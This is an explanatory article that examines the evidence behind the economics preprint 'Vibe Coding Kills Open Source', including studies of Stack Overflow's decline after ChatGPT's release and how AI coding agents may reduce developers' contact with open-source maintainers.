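# Evidence that AI coding tools reduce developers' contact with open-source projects: the data behind "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

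## What the paper says about developers and open-source projects

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and redistribute under its licence. Most programs contain a lot of it. A developer who needs a calendar or a map on a website rarely writes one from scratch. Instead, they install a package (also called a library), which is reusable software that someone else has published, and build on it. Packages often depend on other packages too. Sam Learner writes in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, a July 2026 magazine article, that the app of his own newspaper, the Financial Times, depends on more than 2,000 packages.

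A package stays usable only as long as it has a maintainer, who keeps it working, answers its users and decides which changes to accept. Daniel Stenberg does this full time for cURL, a tool for moving data across the internet. Its core component has more than 20 billion installations, by the project's own estimate. Many other maintainers do the same work without pay.

In a preprint first posted on 21 January 2026, four economists, Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann, argued that AI coding tools undermine this arrangement. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a London-based research organisation, issued the paper as Discussion Paper No. 21145 in February. Preprints and discussion papers both circulate research before a journal has accepted it. Koren is a professor at Central European University in Vienna. All four began as specialists in international trade,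 and the mathematical model at the core of the paper reflects that background. In it, packages of differing quality compete for users, much as exporters compete in standard trade models.

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue that AI coding tools have two opposing effects on open source. Coding agents, AI systems such as Claude Code or Cursor that write, run and change code over many steps, make software easier to build, which on its own should lead to more packages. But someone who gets a package through an agent may never read its documentation, report a bug or otherwise interact with the maintainer, and many maintainers are rewarded through these contacts. In the model, this reward falls in proportion to the share of users who come through an AI, and over the long run the loss outweighs the productivity gain. Fewer people write and share packages,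 average quality falls, and users are worse off even though the tools have made them more productive. The authors conclude that open source can keep its present scale under widespread vibe coding only if maintainers find very different ways of earning a return.

This result holds when maintainers earn only through direct contact with users, a condition the title leaves out. Koren defended the title in *Agentic Coding and the Economics of Open Source* (2026), an episode of the podcast Practical AI, saying that it is not clickbait if it is true. 404 Media's *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue* went further, opening with the claim that vibe coding was already killing open source, and faster than anyone had predicted. The theorem describes where a market would settle under stated assumptions and includes no observation of open source dying.

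Koren and his co-authors also use "vibe coding" more broadly than most people do. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, describes it in the usual way, as a short loop in which a person states an intent, the AI generates code, and the person evaluates and refines it. Others, including Huang, Reyna and colleagues in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), reserve the term for people who trust the AI and do not check its code. By that definition, experienced developers do not vibe code at all. In Koren's paper, any use of a package through an AI instead of directly counts as vibe coding. An engineer who inspects every line the agent writes is therefore a vibe coder in the model if she has no direct contact with the project whose package she is using.

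### One package, by hand and through an agent

Suppose a developer is building a restaurant website and wants a booking calendar. Without an AI tool, she searches for calendar packages and opens the documentation for two or three, on sites where the maintainers may also advertise a paid version or their consulting services. She picks one and installs it from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which adds one to the package's download count.

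Then the calendar starts its weeks on the wrong day. She searches Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, finds nothing and posts a question. Someone replies that the package has a bug, and the exchange stays online for others with the same problem. Most open-source projects are hosted on GitHub, a platform for sharing and jointly editing code, so she files an issue there. An issue is an entry in the project's issue tracker, the public list where users report bugs and request features. If she can fix the bug herself, she submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the maintainer reviews and merges if it is good. She may also give the project a star, GitHub's public mark of approval. Someone who does this often enough learns how the project works internally, and Learner describes how such people used to become trusted maintainers.

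Now she asks a coding agent for a restaurant website with a booking calendar. The agent chooses a calendar package and installs it from npm, so the download count rises just as before. Because the model behind the agent was trained on documentation and code, she doesn't need to open the project's pages, where she might have noticed the paid version. When the calendar's weeks start on the wrong day, she complains to the agent instead of posting a public question, and the answer stays in a private conversation. If the fault is in the package, the agent can write code around it or switch to a different calendar. The maintainer then receives no issue or pull request, and the next user runs into the same bug. She may never learn the project's name, so she has little reason to star it.

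This time she leaves only one of the traces she left the first time, the download. A package's downloads and its human contacts can therefore diverge, so a rising download count is poor evidence that people are paying attention to the package.

The example is extreme but realistic. Koren told Practical AI that he can ask for a website with a number of features and never look at the libraries inside it. Other developers check more closely. When Huang and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers working with agents, nine reviewed every change, and two of those working on unfamiliar tasks refused packages that the agent tried to install. A developer who refuses a package still exercises some judgement about it, though not necessarily by visiting the project. How many of the contacts disappear in practice depends on how people work with agents, and we can only learn that by observing them.

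### What maintainers get out of contact

In *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, the economists Lerner and Tirole (2000) asked why thousands of first-rate programmers would contribute freely to a public good. They gave altruism limited weight, since many of the beneficiaries are well-off individuals or Fortune 500 companies, and nobody had explained why programmers should be more selfless than people in other industries. From case studies of the Apache web server, the Perl language and the mail program Sendmail, they concluded that "career concerns" explain a good deal. This is a term from labour economics for the incentive to put in effort now because future employers will judge the results. Open-source work suits this well because anyone can see the work and who did it. The January preprint cites the journal version, *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002).

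Learner's own career is an example. Before he worked in newsrooms, he built a free tool that traced the downstream paths of rivers, and it drew a larger audience than all his Financial Times stories combined. He released it a few months before interviewing for his job, and he sees a direct link between the two. But the public looked at his tool directly, while a developer whose package sits several layers down in other people's software is harder to notice and depends more on the developers who read the documentation or report bugs.

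Contact can also bring in money. A company that relies on a package may find the maintainer through the documentation and hire them as a consultant. Other projects sell a paid product alongside the free package. The preprint's main example is Tailwind CSS, a popular package for styling websites. Its makers offer theirs on the project's website, so developers who don't visit the site miss the offer.

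Some of what maintainers get from open source is human connection rather than jobs or money. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) reports on a discussion of AI tools among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference. Over more than two hours, they kept coming back to the loss of human connection. Fifteen people at one conference cannot represent maintainers in general, but their discussion points to a loss that revenue figures would not measure.

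The model combines all of this into a single number, the reward per user. Koren justified this to Practical AI by saying that whatever developers care about is roughly proportional to the human attention they get. He added that open source is unusually exposed because its margins are thin, so a project needs very many users, whereas a seller of proprietary software can survive on a few rich clients.

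That proportionality is a strong assumption, and it fits some maintainers much better than others. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, sorts people who publish code into those who want to build a company or a product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who enjoy making other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. People in the first two groups need an audience. It is less clear what someone in the last group loses when an agent installs the package, unless they wanted thanks or companionship. Some maintainers also draw a salary. Rich Harris, who created the web framework Svelte, has worked on it as an employee of the cloud company Vercel since 2021, and his pay does not vary with each visit to the documentation. The preprint cites a survey estimate that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open source, mostly as their employees' working time. Its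 authors include such income in an extension of the model, but judge that in many parts of open source it falls well short of replacing the rewards of direct contact.

### The evidence in the preprint

The theory depends on the premise that AI use reduces developers' contact with open-source projects. The authors present their observations in Section 2.3 of the preprint, and these support the premise much better for some kinds of contact than for others.

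The evidence is strongest for public questions, the only kind of contact for which the preprint has a causal estimate. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" cites a study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, who compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it, and attributed a fall of about 25 percent to the chatbot. An early version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), put the fall at 16 percent. But the study measures the effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Koren places much of the shift to agents in 2025. Developers who pasted an error message into ChatGPT in early 2023 had usually still chosen and installed the package themselves, and may well have read its documentation first. The study therefore shows that a chatbot replaced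 one kind of contact, but it cannot show that agents replace the whole chain.

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" also cites a count of Stack Overflow questions that Gergely Orosz published in May 2025 in his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. The count extends further into the period of coding agents and shows how far the number of questions had fallen by then. The count alone cannot separate the effect of AI from other possible reasons people left the site.

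The evidence about documentation is one person's statement about his own project. In January 2026, Adam Wathan, the creator of Tailwind CSS, commented on a pull request that proposed adding a version of Tailwind's documentation for language models. He wrote that traffic to the documentation had dropped, and revenue with it, while more people than ever were using the package. Wathan is well placed to know, since he can see the site's traffic and the company's accounts. But his comment covers a single package that depends unusually heavily on its website, and it includes no traffic figures over time that others could check or compare with other projects.

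The preprint gives no counts of issues over time, for Tailwind or any other package, that would show users filing fewer bug reports. It does cite Stenberg, who put the share of AI-generated junk among cURL's security reports in 2025 at about 20 percent. In that case, AI was adding to the contact maintainers received, though the added contact was unwanted.

This gap is easy to miss because the second sentence of the abstract mentions documentation and bug reports. It describes vibe coding as an agent assembling open-source software, "often without users directly reading documentation, reporting bugs". That line is part of a definition rather than a finding, since nobody had measured how often this happens. The description may still be accurate, and people who have let an agent build a small website will recognise it.

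A direct test would follow developers from before they started using an agent until some time after, recording which project pages they opened, where they asked questions and how many issues they filed. None of the datasets the preprint cites does this for users of Claude Code, Cursor or Lovable, a service that builds whole web applications from a description. One study it cites estimates that the share of Python functions on GitHub written by AI rose from almost nothing to 29 percent within two years. The field experiments it cites found that people got 26 to 56 percent more work done with coding assistants. Both kinds of study bear on how fast people adopt the tools and why, but neither records visits to open-source projects.

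Huang and colleagues, whom the preprint also cites, come closest. They observed 13 developers for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, of whom 58 had used Claude Code and 51 had used Cursor. They asked about control, including how people plan, what they check and which tasks they hand over. For the survey, they sought out people who were keen on AI. They did not set out to count documentation visits, public questions or bug reports, and they had no earlier period for comparison.

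Koren told Practical AI in April 2026 that there was "very little data" when the four wrote the paper, so they reasoned from how an economist would expect people to respond to incentives. By the time he spoke, they had begun collecting their own data on whether the packages that AI models recommend gain downloads without gaining stars on GitHub.

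## The study of Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release

The preprint's causal estimate of the fall in Stack Overflow activity comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, PNAS Nexus, 2024). The paper's data end in May 2023, so it covers only an early version of ChatGPT. The chatbot's release on 30 November 2022 gives the study a sharp starting date, because only a small circle of people had used it before then and it spread about as fast as any technology has.

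### Why a before-and-after count is not enough

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted answers posted before and after ChatGPT's release and found a 22 percent fall, from 543,533 to 425,391. This simple comparison doesn't show how much of the fall ChatGPT caused, because Stack Overflow had been losing posts for years and posting also dips around holidays.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by bringing in a second group that the event should not have touched. Here is an example with invented numbers:

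| | Posts per week before | Posts per week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site whose users have the chatbot | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Comparison site | 200 | 180 | −10% |

The comparison site lost 10 percent of its posts without any chatbot. If the first site had also lost 10 percent, it would have fallen from 1,000 posts to 900. It fell to 700, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is the drop from 900 to 700, which is 22 percent rather than the full 30.

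The calculation assumes that both sites would have changed at the same rate without the chatbot, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If the first site had already been shrinking 10 percent faster than the comparison site in every earlier half-year, it would have fallen to about 810 posts anyway, and the chatbot would account for a fall of only 14 percent. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so researchers check whether the two sites moved together before its release, and then have to argue that nothing else affected only one of them afterwards.

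### Five sites and one regression

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues collected every question and answer on Stack Overflow, 58 million posts in all, and on four other question sites. For comparison, they needed sites that resembled Stack Overflow but whose users had less reason or opportunity to switch to ChatGPT.

Two of the four sites, Mathematics (for university-level questions) and Math Overflow (for research), cover mathematics. Their users could access ChatGPT, but it would not have helped them much. The free version scored at or below the 20th percentile on advanced high-school mathematics exams. The other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site with a similar format, are for programmers. ChatGPT was good at answering their questions, but OpenAI did not officially offer it in Russia or mainland China, so users there needed a VPN, a service that disguises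 a user's location.

The main analysis runs from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, with 48 weeks before the release and 25 after. The regression is short:

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \cdot \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

The left side is the logarithm of the number of posts on site $p$ in week $t$. The term $\alpha_p$ is a constant for each site, which accounts for Stack Overflow being far larger than Math Overflow. The term $\lambda_t$ is a constant for each week, which accounts for anything that affected all five sites at once, such as Christmas. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of the release onwards and 0 everywhere else, and $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient $\beta$ is therefore the change on Stack Overflow beyond the change on the other sites, and corresponds to the gap between 700 and 900.

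The estimate of $\beta$ is −0.163, which converts to an average fall of 15 percent over the six months after the release. Separate estimates for each week show a steady decline starting about eight weeks after the release. By the end of the study, at the end of April 2023, the gap had levelled off at around 25 percent, which is the figure often quoted.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, the first version of the paper, from July 2023, gave 16 percent in its abstract. Both versions find an average decline of 15 or 16 percent and a final decline near 25 percent, but the first abstract reports the average and the published one reports the final level. The model also changed. The first version used data from January 2019 onwards and included a separate linear trend for each site, while the published version starts in 2022 and uses such trends only in a robustness check.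 The coefficient barely moved, from −0.170 to −0.163, which suggests that the result does not depend much on these choices.

The standard error on the 15 percent average is large enough that a fall of anywhere from roughly 5 to 24 percent would fit the data. For questions alone, the average fall is 10 percent, and the plausible range runs from a fall of about 20 percent to no fall at all. This result is significant only at the weakest conventional level.

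Questions matter more than answers for the argument about open source, because a developer stuck on a package makes contact by asking. Koren and colleagues wrote that access to ChatGPT reduced "Stack Overflow activity" by about 25 percent. This is correct for total activity, but the Stack Overflow study does not show that questions alone fell by 25 percent. They also described the comparison sites as platforms with limited access to ChatGPT, which is true of the Russian and Chinese sites but not of the two mathematics sites.

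Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as more than five years' worth of the earlier decline, but by their own figure of roughly 7,000 fewer weekly posts each year, it is closer to three.

### Which posts disappeared

Posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than posts on the site as a whole, and across 69 programming languages, the more popular ones, measured by number of projects on GitHub, tended to have larger declines (a correlation of −0.45). This fits the idea that people switched to ChatGPT where it worked well, since its training data contained far more code in popular languages. Posts about CUDA, a tool widely used in AI for running calculations on graphics cards, rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The language results are weaker evidence than the main estimate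 because the other sites do not use the same topic labels, so each language could only be compared with its own past trend.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found much the same pattern by topic, including for particular packages. Questions about React, Django and pandas, three popular open-source packages, were among those that fell most. Questions about Spring, an open-source framework for large business applications, and about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services fell less. Burtch and colleagues suggest that the answers to these questions often depend on a company's private set-up, which a chatbot had not seen. If so, the makers of self-contained, heavily documented packages stood to lose more public questions than the makers of complicated business software.

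The studies disagree about who stopped posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how often the author had posted before, and measured the change relative to the comparison sites, excluding Segmentfault, for which they had no user histories. Posts fell by about 8 percent among first-time posters, about 22 percent among both people with 1 to 10 earlier posts and people with 11 to 100, and about 15 percent among people with more than 100. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after the release, and concluded that newer users were the ones leaving.

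Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier. If question sites in general were attracting fewer newcomers, that comparison would show a large loss of new users on Stack Overflow, while a comparison with other sites would show a small one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list the disagreement as a question for future work.

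A later study, *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026), selected people who had mostly asked questions in the year before the release and people who had mostly answered them. After the release, the habitual askers asked less and answered more, and the habitual answerers answered less. But some of this would probably have happened without ChatGPT, because people selected for asking unusually many questions in one year tend to ask fewer the next. That change would also appear exactly at the release, because the selection period ends there.

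Another finding in the same paper does point to ChatGPT. The askers' new answers came to resemble those that GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, gave to the same questions, and the people who had posted the questions accepted them less often. *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* likewise found that people who used generative AI on Stack Overflow posted more answers than before, and shorter ones. The chatbot gave people a reason not to post but also made posting easier, which means that the number of posts people wrote without help fell by more than the total.

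#### Easy questions and hard ones

The loss of questions would matter less if ChatGPT had replaced only trivial or badly written ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues checked this using other users' votes, counting a post as good if it had more upvotes than downvotes after five weeks and bad if it had fewer. The share of bad questions stayed flat after the release, and neither share changed for answers. They concluded that ChatGPT was displacing good posts along with the rest.

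The authors acknowledged, though, that votes are a poor measure of difficulty and that people might be posting harder questions. Later work shows that they were, but the shift was small in the first six months. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), which used the same months a year earlier as its control, found some increase in difficulty and an increase in question length of 6 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much question length normally varies.

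Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model grade a sample of 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The code in the questions also became more complex. The percentages are shares of questions, so they don't show that people asked more advanced questions than before, only that basic questions declined faster. Almost all of the decline in basic questions was in topics where Stack Overflow already had plenty of material for a model to learn from. The study had no comparison site, but the change is so large and steady that any other cause would have to be large too.

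This makes it harder to judge how much the loss matters to a maintainer. Few people enjoy answering the same beginner's question repeatedly, but a beginner who asks how to install a package has just discovered it, and in Koren's model she counts as much as an expert.

### Whether the comparison sites were a fair guide

Users of the comparison sites had some exposure to ChatGPT. Some programmers in Russia and China used VPNs to reach it, and some mathematicians surely tried it as well. Any posts those sites lost to ChatGPT make Stack Overflow's loss look smaller, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25 percent estimate a lower bound.

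That would be right if exposure were the only problem, but others could push the estimate the opposite way. The most obvious is Stack Overflow's long decline. Its weekly posts were falling by 7,000 a year, more than a tenth of their 2022 level. If the comparison sites had been holding steady, a gap of several percent would have opened between 2022 and early 2023 even without a chatbot. The researchers' answer is fairly convincing. The sites moved in similar ways in the weeks before the release, and the result hardly changed when the researchers gave each site its own trend. A slow drift also does not produce a 25 percent gap in five months.

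Seasonal differences between the sites are a smaller concern. The period before the release covers January to November, and the period after covers December to May. If students use the mathematics sites mainly during term, those sites would look busier after the release for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, and Stack Overflow would look worse by comparison. The weekly constants in the regression remove only the seasonal swings that all five sites share. The paper reports that the result holds without the Russian and Chinese sites, but that leaves only the two mathematics sites for comparison, where this problem would be greatest. Burtch and colleagues compared the same calendar months in both years and still found a clear fall in questions, which eases this concern.

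Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it, a change specific to that site. *Unraveling the Impact* studies the effect of this ban, using the Reddit community AskProgramming as the comparison, and finds fewer questions, fewer answers and probably fewer first-time contributors on Stack Overflow afterwards. The two studies therefore attribute changes that followed the same few days to different causes, one to ChatGPT's release and the other to the ban.

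Weekly data cannot separate the effects of ChatGPT's release and Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT-written answers, which came days apart. Stack Overflow would not have needed the ban without ChatGPT, so in one sense ChatGPT caused the whole fall. But the argument about open source depends on people asking a chatbot instead of other people, and a user who stops writing answers because of a new rule is not doing that. Among the more experienced users, answers fell more than questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspect that answering had become less rewarding as the audience shrank, but the ban would also explain the difference.

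The broadest challenge is *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026), which compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby communities, where people mostly share projects and photos. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the first group rose by 5 percent relative to the second, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4 percent.

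Ibrahim and Zaki then ran the same calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT did not exist and the true effect had to be zero. In communities built around idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things, posts fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT's release. That drop is not strong evidence that people switched to a chatbot, because these communities had been losing 18 percent a year, relative to the hobby groups, for at least five years. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that posting trends in different kinds of online community diverge even without ChatGPT, by amounts as large as any effect that researchers have attributed to it. They add that when Stack Overflow is compared with other websites, the estimate of ChatGPT's effect also includes the effect of anything else that changed only Stack Overflow.

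The Reddit researchers' criticism is valid on the ban. It is weaker on drift, because they measured drift between groups of Reddit communities, not between Stack Overflow and its four comparison sites, where the 2024 study had checked for it. They also overstate their case when they write that no earlier study used a comparison group that AI could not easily replace over the same months, since the 2024 study chose the mathematics sites for that reason. They do not claim to have overturned the Stack Overflow result. They think the two platforms may differ, for instance because Stack Overflow's strict posting rules give people with a borderline question more reason to try a chatbot first.

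### Other estimates of the same event

Several teams have measured the effect of ChatGPT's release on question sites, with different methods:

| Study | What it counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow posts | Four other question sites | −15% on average, about −25% by late April 2023 |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions only | Four other question sites | −10% on average |
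| Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) | Stack Overflow questions | A control group | −2.6% on average |
| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Stack Overflow questions | Several designs | −14% on average, −28% by May 2023 |
| Burtch and colleagues | Visits to Stack Overflow | A weighted mix of other popular websites | −12% |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Posts in Reddit advice communities | Reddit hobby communities | +5%, not significant |

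The two middle rows come from the same project. In *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer* (2023), a conference paper, Xue, Wang and colleagues reported that questions had fallen by 2.6 percent. The journal version, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2026), reported a 14 percent fall. Such different results from one team studying the same event on the same website are a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure. The journal version also found that simpler and lower-quality questions were the most likely to disappear and that the effects were stronger among inexperienced users. Both findings conflict with the PNAS Nexus study.

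Still, every study of Stack Overflow in the table finds a decline, and the two that tracked the decline over time estimate it at 25 to 28 percent by spring 2023. The size is open to reasonable dispute, but it is much harder to argue that ChatGPT had no effect, since it could answer the site's questions so well and the losses were greatest in the topics it handled best.

Burtch and colleagues found no decline in the Reddit developer communities they studied, which cover many of the same topics as Stack Overflow. They attribute this to "social fabric", meaning that people go to Reddit partly for the company, which a chatbot replaces less well than it replaces an answer. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. A daily count of Reddit posts also mixes requests for help with news, opinions and people showing off what they have built, so a fall in requests could be hard to see. Ibrahim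 and Zaki's study cannot settle this for programmers, because only three of its 26 advice communities are about programming.

Even so, the contrast is a reason not to treat Stack Overflow as a proxy for every kind of contact. People used it to get quick answers from strangers, with little conversation, which is about the easiest kind of contact for a chatbot to replace. Reporting a bug to the person who can fix it is different, because a chatbot in 2023 could not fix the package for everyone else.

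### Posts, reading and learning

Very few of the people who use Stack Overflow write anything there. Estimates by Burtch and colleagues imply that the site had about 8 million visitors a day before ChatGPT's release, when people were writing fewer than 9,000 posts a day, or roughly one post for every thousand visitors. Either posting or readership could therefore fall sharply without the other falling.

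Of the researchers covered here, only Burtch and colleagues measured visits. Using daily traffic figures for the 1,000 most popular websites, they built a weighted mix of other sites whose traffic had closely followed Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release, and used it to predict Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT. Actual traffic was about a million visitors a day lower than predicted, or 12 percent, so reading did fall. However, the mix was based on only three months of earlier traffic, and one that matched Stack Overflow for a single autumn may not continue to match it.

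Individual responses to the 2023 Stack Overflow Developer Survey offer some support. Among the 89,184 respondents, those who used ChatGPT were less likely to visit the site daily than otherwise similar developers who did not. They were also less likely to post every week, but only by 0.8 percentage points. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the survey probably understates the difference, since Stack Overflow recruited many respondents through its own site and people who had already left were unlikely to see the invitation. The evidence is also only a correlation, and developers who took up ChatGPT early may have differed in ways the survey did not ask about.

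None of this measures learning. Someone who gets a working answer from a chatbot may understand the package better than someone who copied code from an old thread, or may not understand it at all.

Visits to Stack Overflow also don't show whether a developer opened the package's own documentation. None of these studies counted how many of the missing questions were about faults in a package, which might have led to bug reports, and how many were about small syntax errors in the developer's own code.

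## Stack Overflow's decline before and after the study

The data of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues end in May 2023, when people were still posting more than 66,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow. In September 2026 they posted 969. The site had already been declining for years before ChatGPT's release.

### The number of questions

Stack Overflow belongs to a network of question sites called Stack Exchange, which lets anyone query its database through a page called the Data Explorer. These yearly totals come from a query reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026):

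| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow's busiest month was March 2014, with about 207,000 questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), using a later query, reports 109,120 for November 2022, 17,915 for December 2024 and 1,019 for August 2026. September 2026, the latest complete month, had 969 questions, 99.5 percent below the peak. October had 808 by the 24th, a pace of a little over 1,000 for the month, so the count may have levelled off.

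Learner reported in the Financial Times that Stack Overflow received more than 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT and fewer than 1,500 in June 2026, a fall of roughly 98.5 percent. For the same June, PPC Land reported 1,076 and KIberblick reported 1,705. Some variation is normal because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count usually shrinks over time. For example, hopeseekr's *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats* counted 25,566 questions for December 2024 a few days after the month ended, but the count had fallen to about 17,900 by 2026. Deletion cannot explain, however, why the count for June 2026 was higher in October than in August. All three June figures are 98 or 99 percent below the level before ChatGPT, and the true fall is probably a little steeper because older months have lost more questions to deletion.

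Most of the decline in Stack Overflow questions came before coding agents were in wide use. By December 2024, the monthly number of questions had already fallen by more than four-fifths from its level just before ChatGPT's release. But the largest percentage drop so far came in 2025. Questions fell 41 percent in 2023, 49 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025.

### What was reducing the count before ChatGPT

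Gergely Orosz's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2025), which the January preprint cites, dates the start of the decline to 2014. Stack Overflow had its busiest month that year, and by his account its moderators also became much more efficient at closing questions and removing those they considered low quality. He stopped asking questions around then because he found the site unwelcoming.

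The yearly totals suggest that the decline started later. They peaked in 2016 and stayed above two million until 2017. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* (2026), which uses counts for every month from Stack Exchange's official interface, dates the sustained decline from March 2018, when the count was 14 percent lower than a year earlier. If stricter moderation in 2014 was the cause, its effect took three or four years to appear.

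Stack Overflow's founders wanted each question to work like an encyclopedia entry, with one lasting page that everyone could find. Moderators therefore closed repeated questions as duplicates and linked to the earlier version. As the site covered more topics, newcomers became more likely to have their questions closed this way. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. In April 2018 a vice-president of the company published a post admitting that Stack Overflow "isn't very welcoming".

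The site also had too few people answering. billkarwin, a long-time contributor commenting under hopeseekr's figures, recalls 100 to 200 new questions a day for every person who regularly answered. People who tried to keep up wrote briefly and came across as impatient. He thinks the site never had a plan to handle that many questions.

Another explanation is that the common questions had already been answered. A developer who finds a good answer from 2013 through a search engine has no reason to post. simov-labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026) analyzes 23 million questions, ending two months before ChatGPT's release. It finds that questions from August 2008 had an average score of 65 from users' votes, while those from 2022 averaged near zero. The report interprets this as a sign that the universal questions were used up. But the 2008 questions had been collecting votes for 14 years, and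 the 2022 questions for a few months at most, so some of that difference would appear even if the questions had stayed equally useful.

Billkarwin also doubts that people were running out of new things to ask. He argues that the share of duplicate questions would then have risen steeply, but it rose only modestly. This evidence isn't decisive, because people who searched first and found an old answer had no need to post a duplicate.

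Han and colleagues provide better evidence that the decline after 2022 was not just a continuation of the earlier one. They found that well-covered Python topics lost share to rarely discussed ones after ChatGPT's release, but found no similar shift when they repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2022. If the site had just been slowly running out of common questions, the shift should have appeared in those years too.

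The pandemic makes the earlier trend harder to interpret. Monthly questions rose from about 142,000 in February 2020 to 182,000 in May, as developers working from home searched online for help they would otherwise have sought from colleagues. The count began falling quickly in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. In an earlier article, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* (2025), Orosz adds that around that time developers were joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. He also quotes a reader who blames the site for never offering video answers.

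Orosz concludes that Stack Overflow might have declined even without AI, and that language models sped up its fall. Koren and colleagues use only the second point in their preprint. They cite him for the statement that "overall Stack Overflow traffic has continued to decline sharply". However, his graph shows the number of questions, while traffic normally means visits, which he expected to fall more slowly.

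### Extending the earlier trend to 2026

We can roughly estimate how much these older causes could account for by extending the earlier decline to June 2026 at the same percentage rate and comparing the result with the actual count. People posted 110,192 questions in June 2022, by hopeseekr's count, and about 1,500 in June 2026, using the upper limit of the Financial Times figure. Comparing June with June avoids seasonal differences.

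The earlier trend can be estimated from June 2016 or from June 2020. The count fell from 181,072 in June 2016 to 110,192 in June 2022, an average of 7.9 percent a year, which smooths out the pandemic. From June 2020, when the count was still inflated by the pandemic at 167,817, it fell 19 percent a year to June 2022. That is about the steepest estimate of the earlier trend that the data allow.

| | Slow decline (since 2016) | Fast decline (since 2020) |
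|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall | 7.9% | 19.0% |
| Projected questions, June 2026 | 79,000 | 47,500 |
| Actual questions, June 2026 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Part of the fall the trend accounts for | 29% | 58% |
| Part left to explain | 71% | 42% |

So the older causes could account for more than half of the lost questions, or less than a third. Even on the fast assumption, the site would still have received about 30 times as many questions as it did.

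A straight-line projection gives a very different result. The count fell by 28,800 a year from June 2020 to June 2022, and at that rate it would have reached zero in April 2026 even without AI. But the decline was slowing before ChatGPT arrived, from 25 percent in the year to June 2021 to 13 percent in the next year and 7 percent in the year to November 2022. The drop that followed looks too sudden to be a continuation of the old trend. The count fell by 37 percent in five months, from 108,563 in November 2022 to 68,440 in April 2023, compared with 4 percent over the same months a year earlier.

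AI did not necessarily cause the rest of the decline. Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's policy on AI content also disrupted the series. The strike began in June, after the company told moderators to stop flagging AI-written posts, and ended on 2 August. It seems to have had little immediate effect on the number of questions, which was 66,566 in May, 63,752 in June and 60,302 in August. But it could have driven away people whose answers had made the site worth using. Another commenter under hopeseekr's figures points to the Staging Ground, a newer feature that lowers the count by filtering out poor questions.

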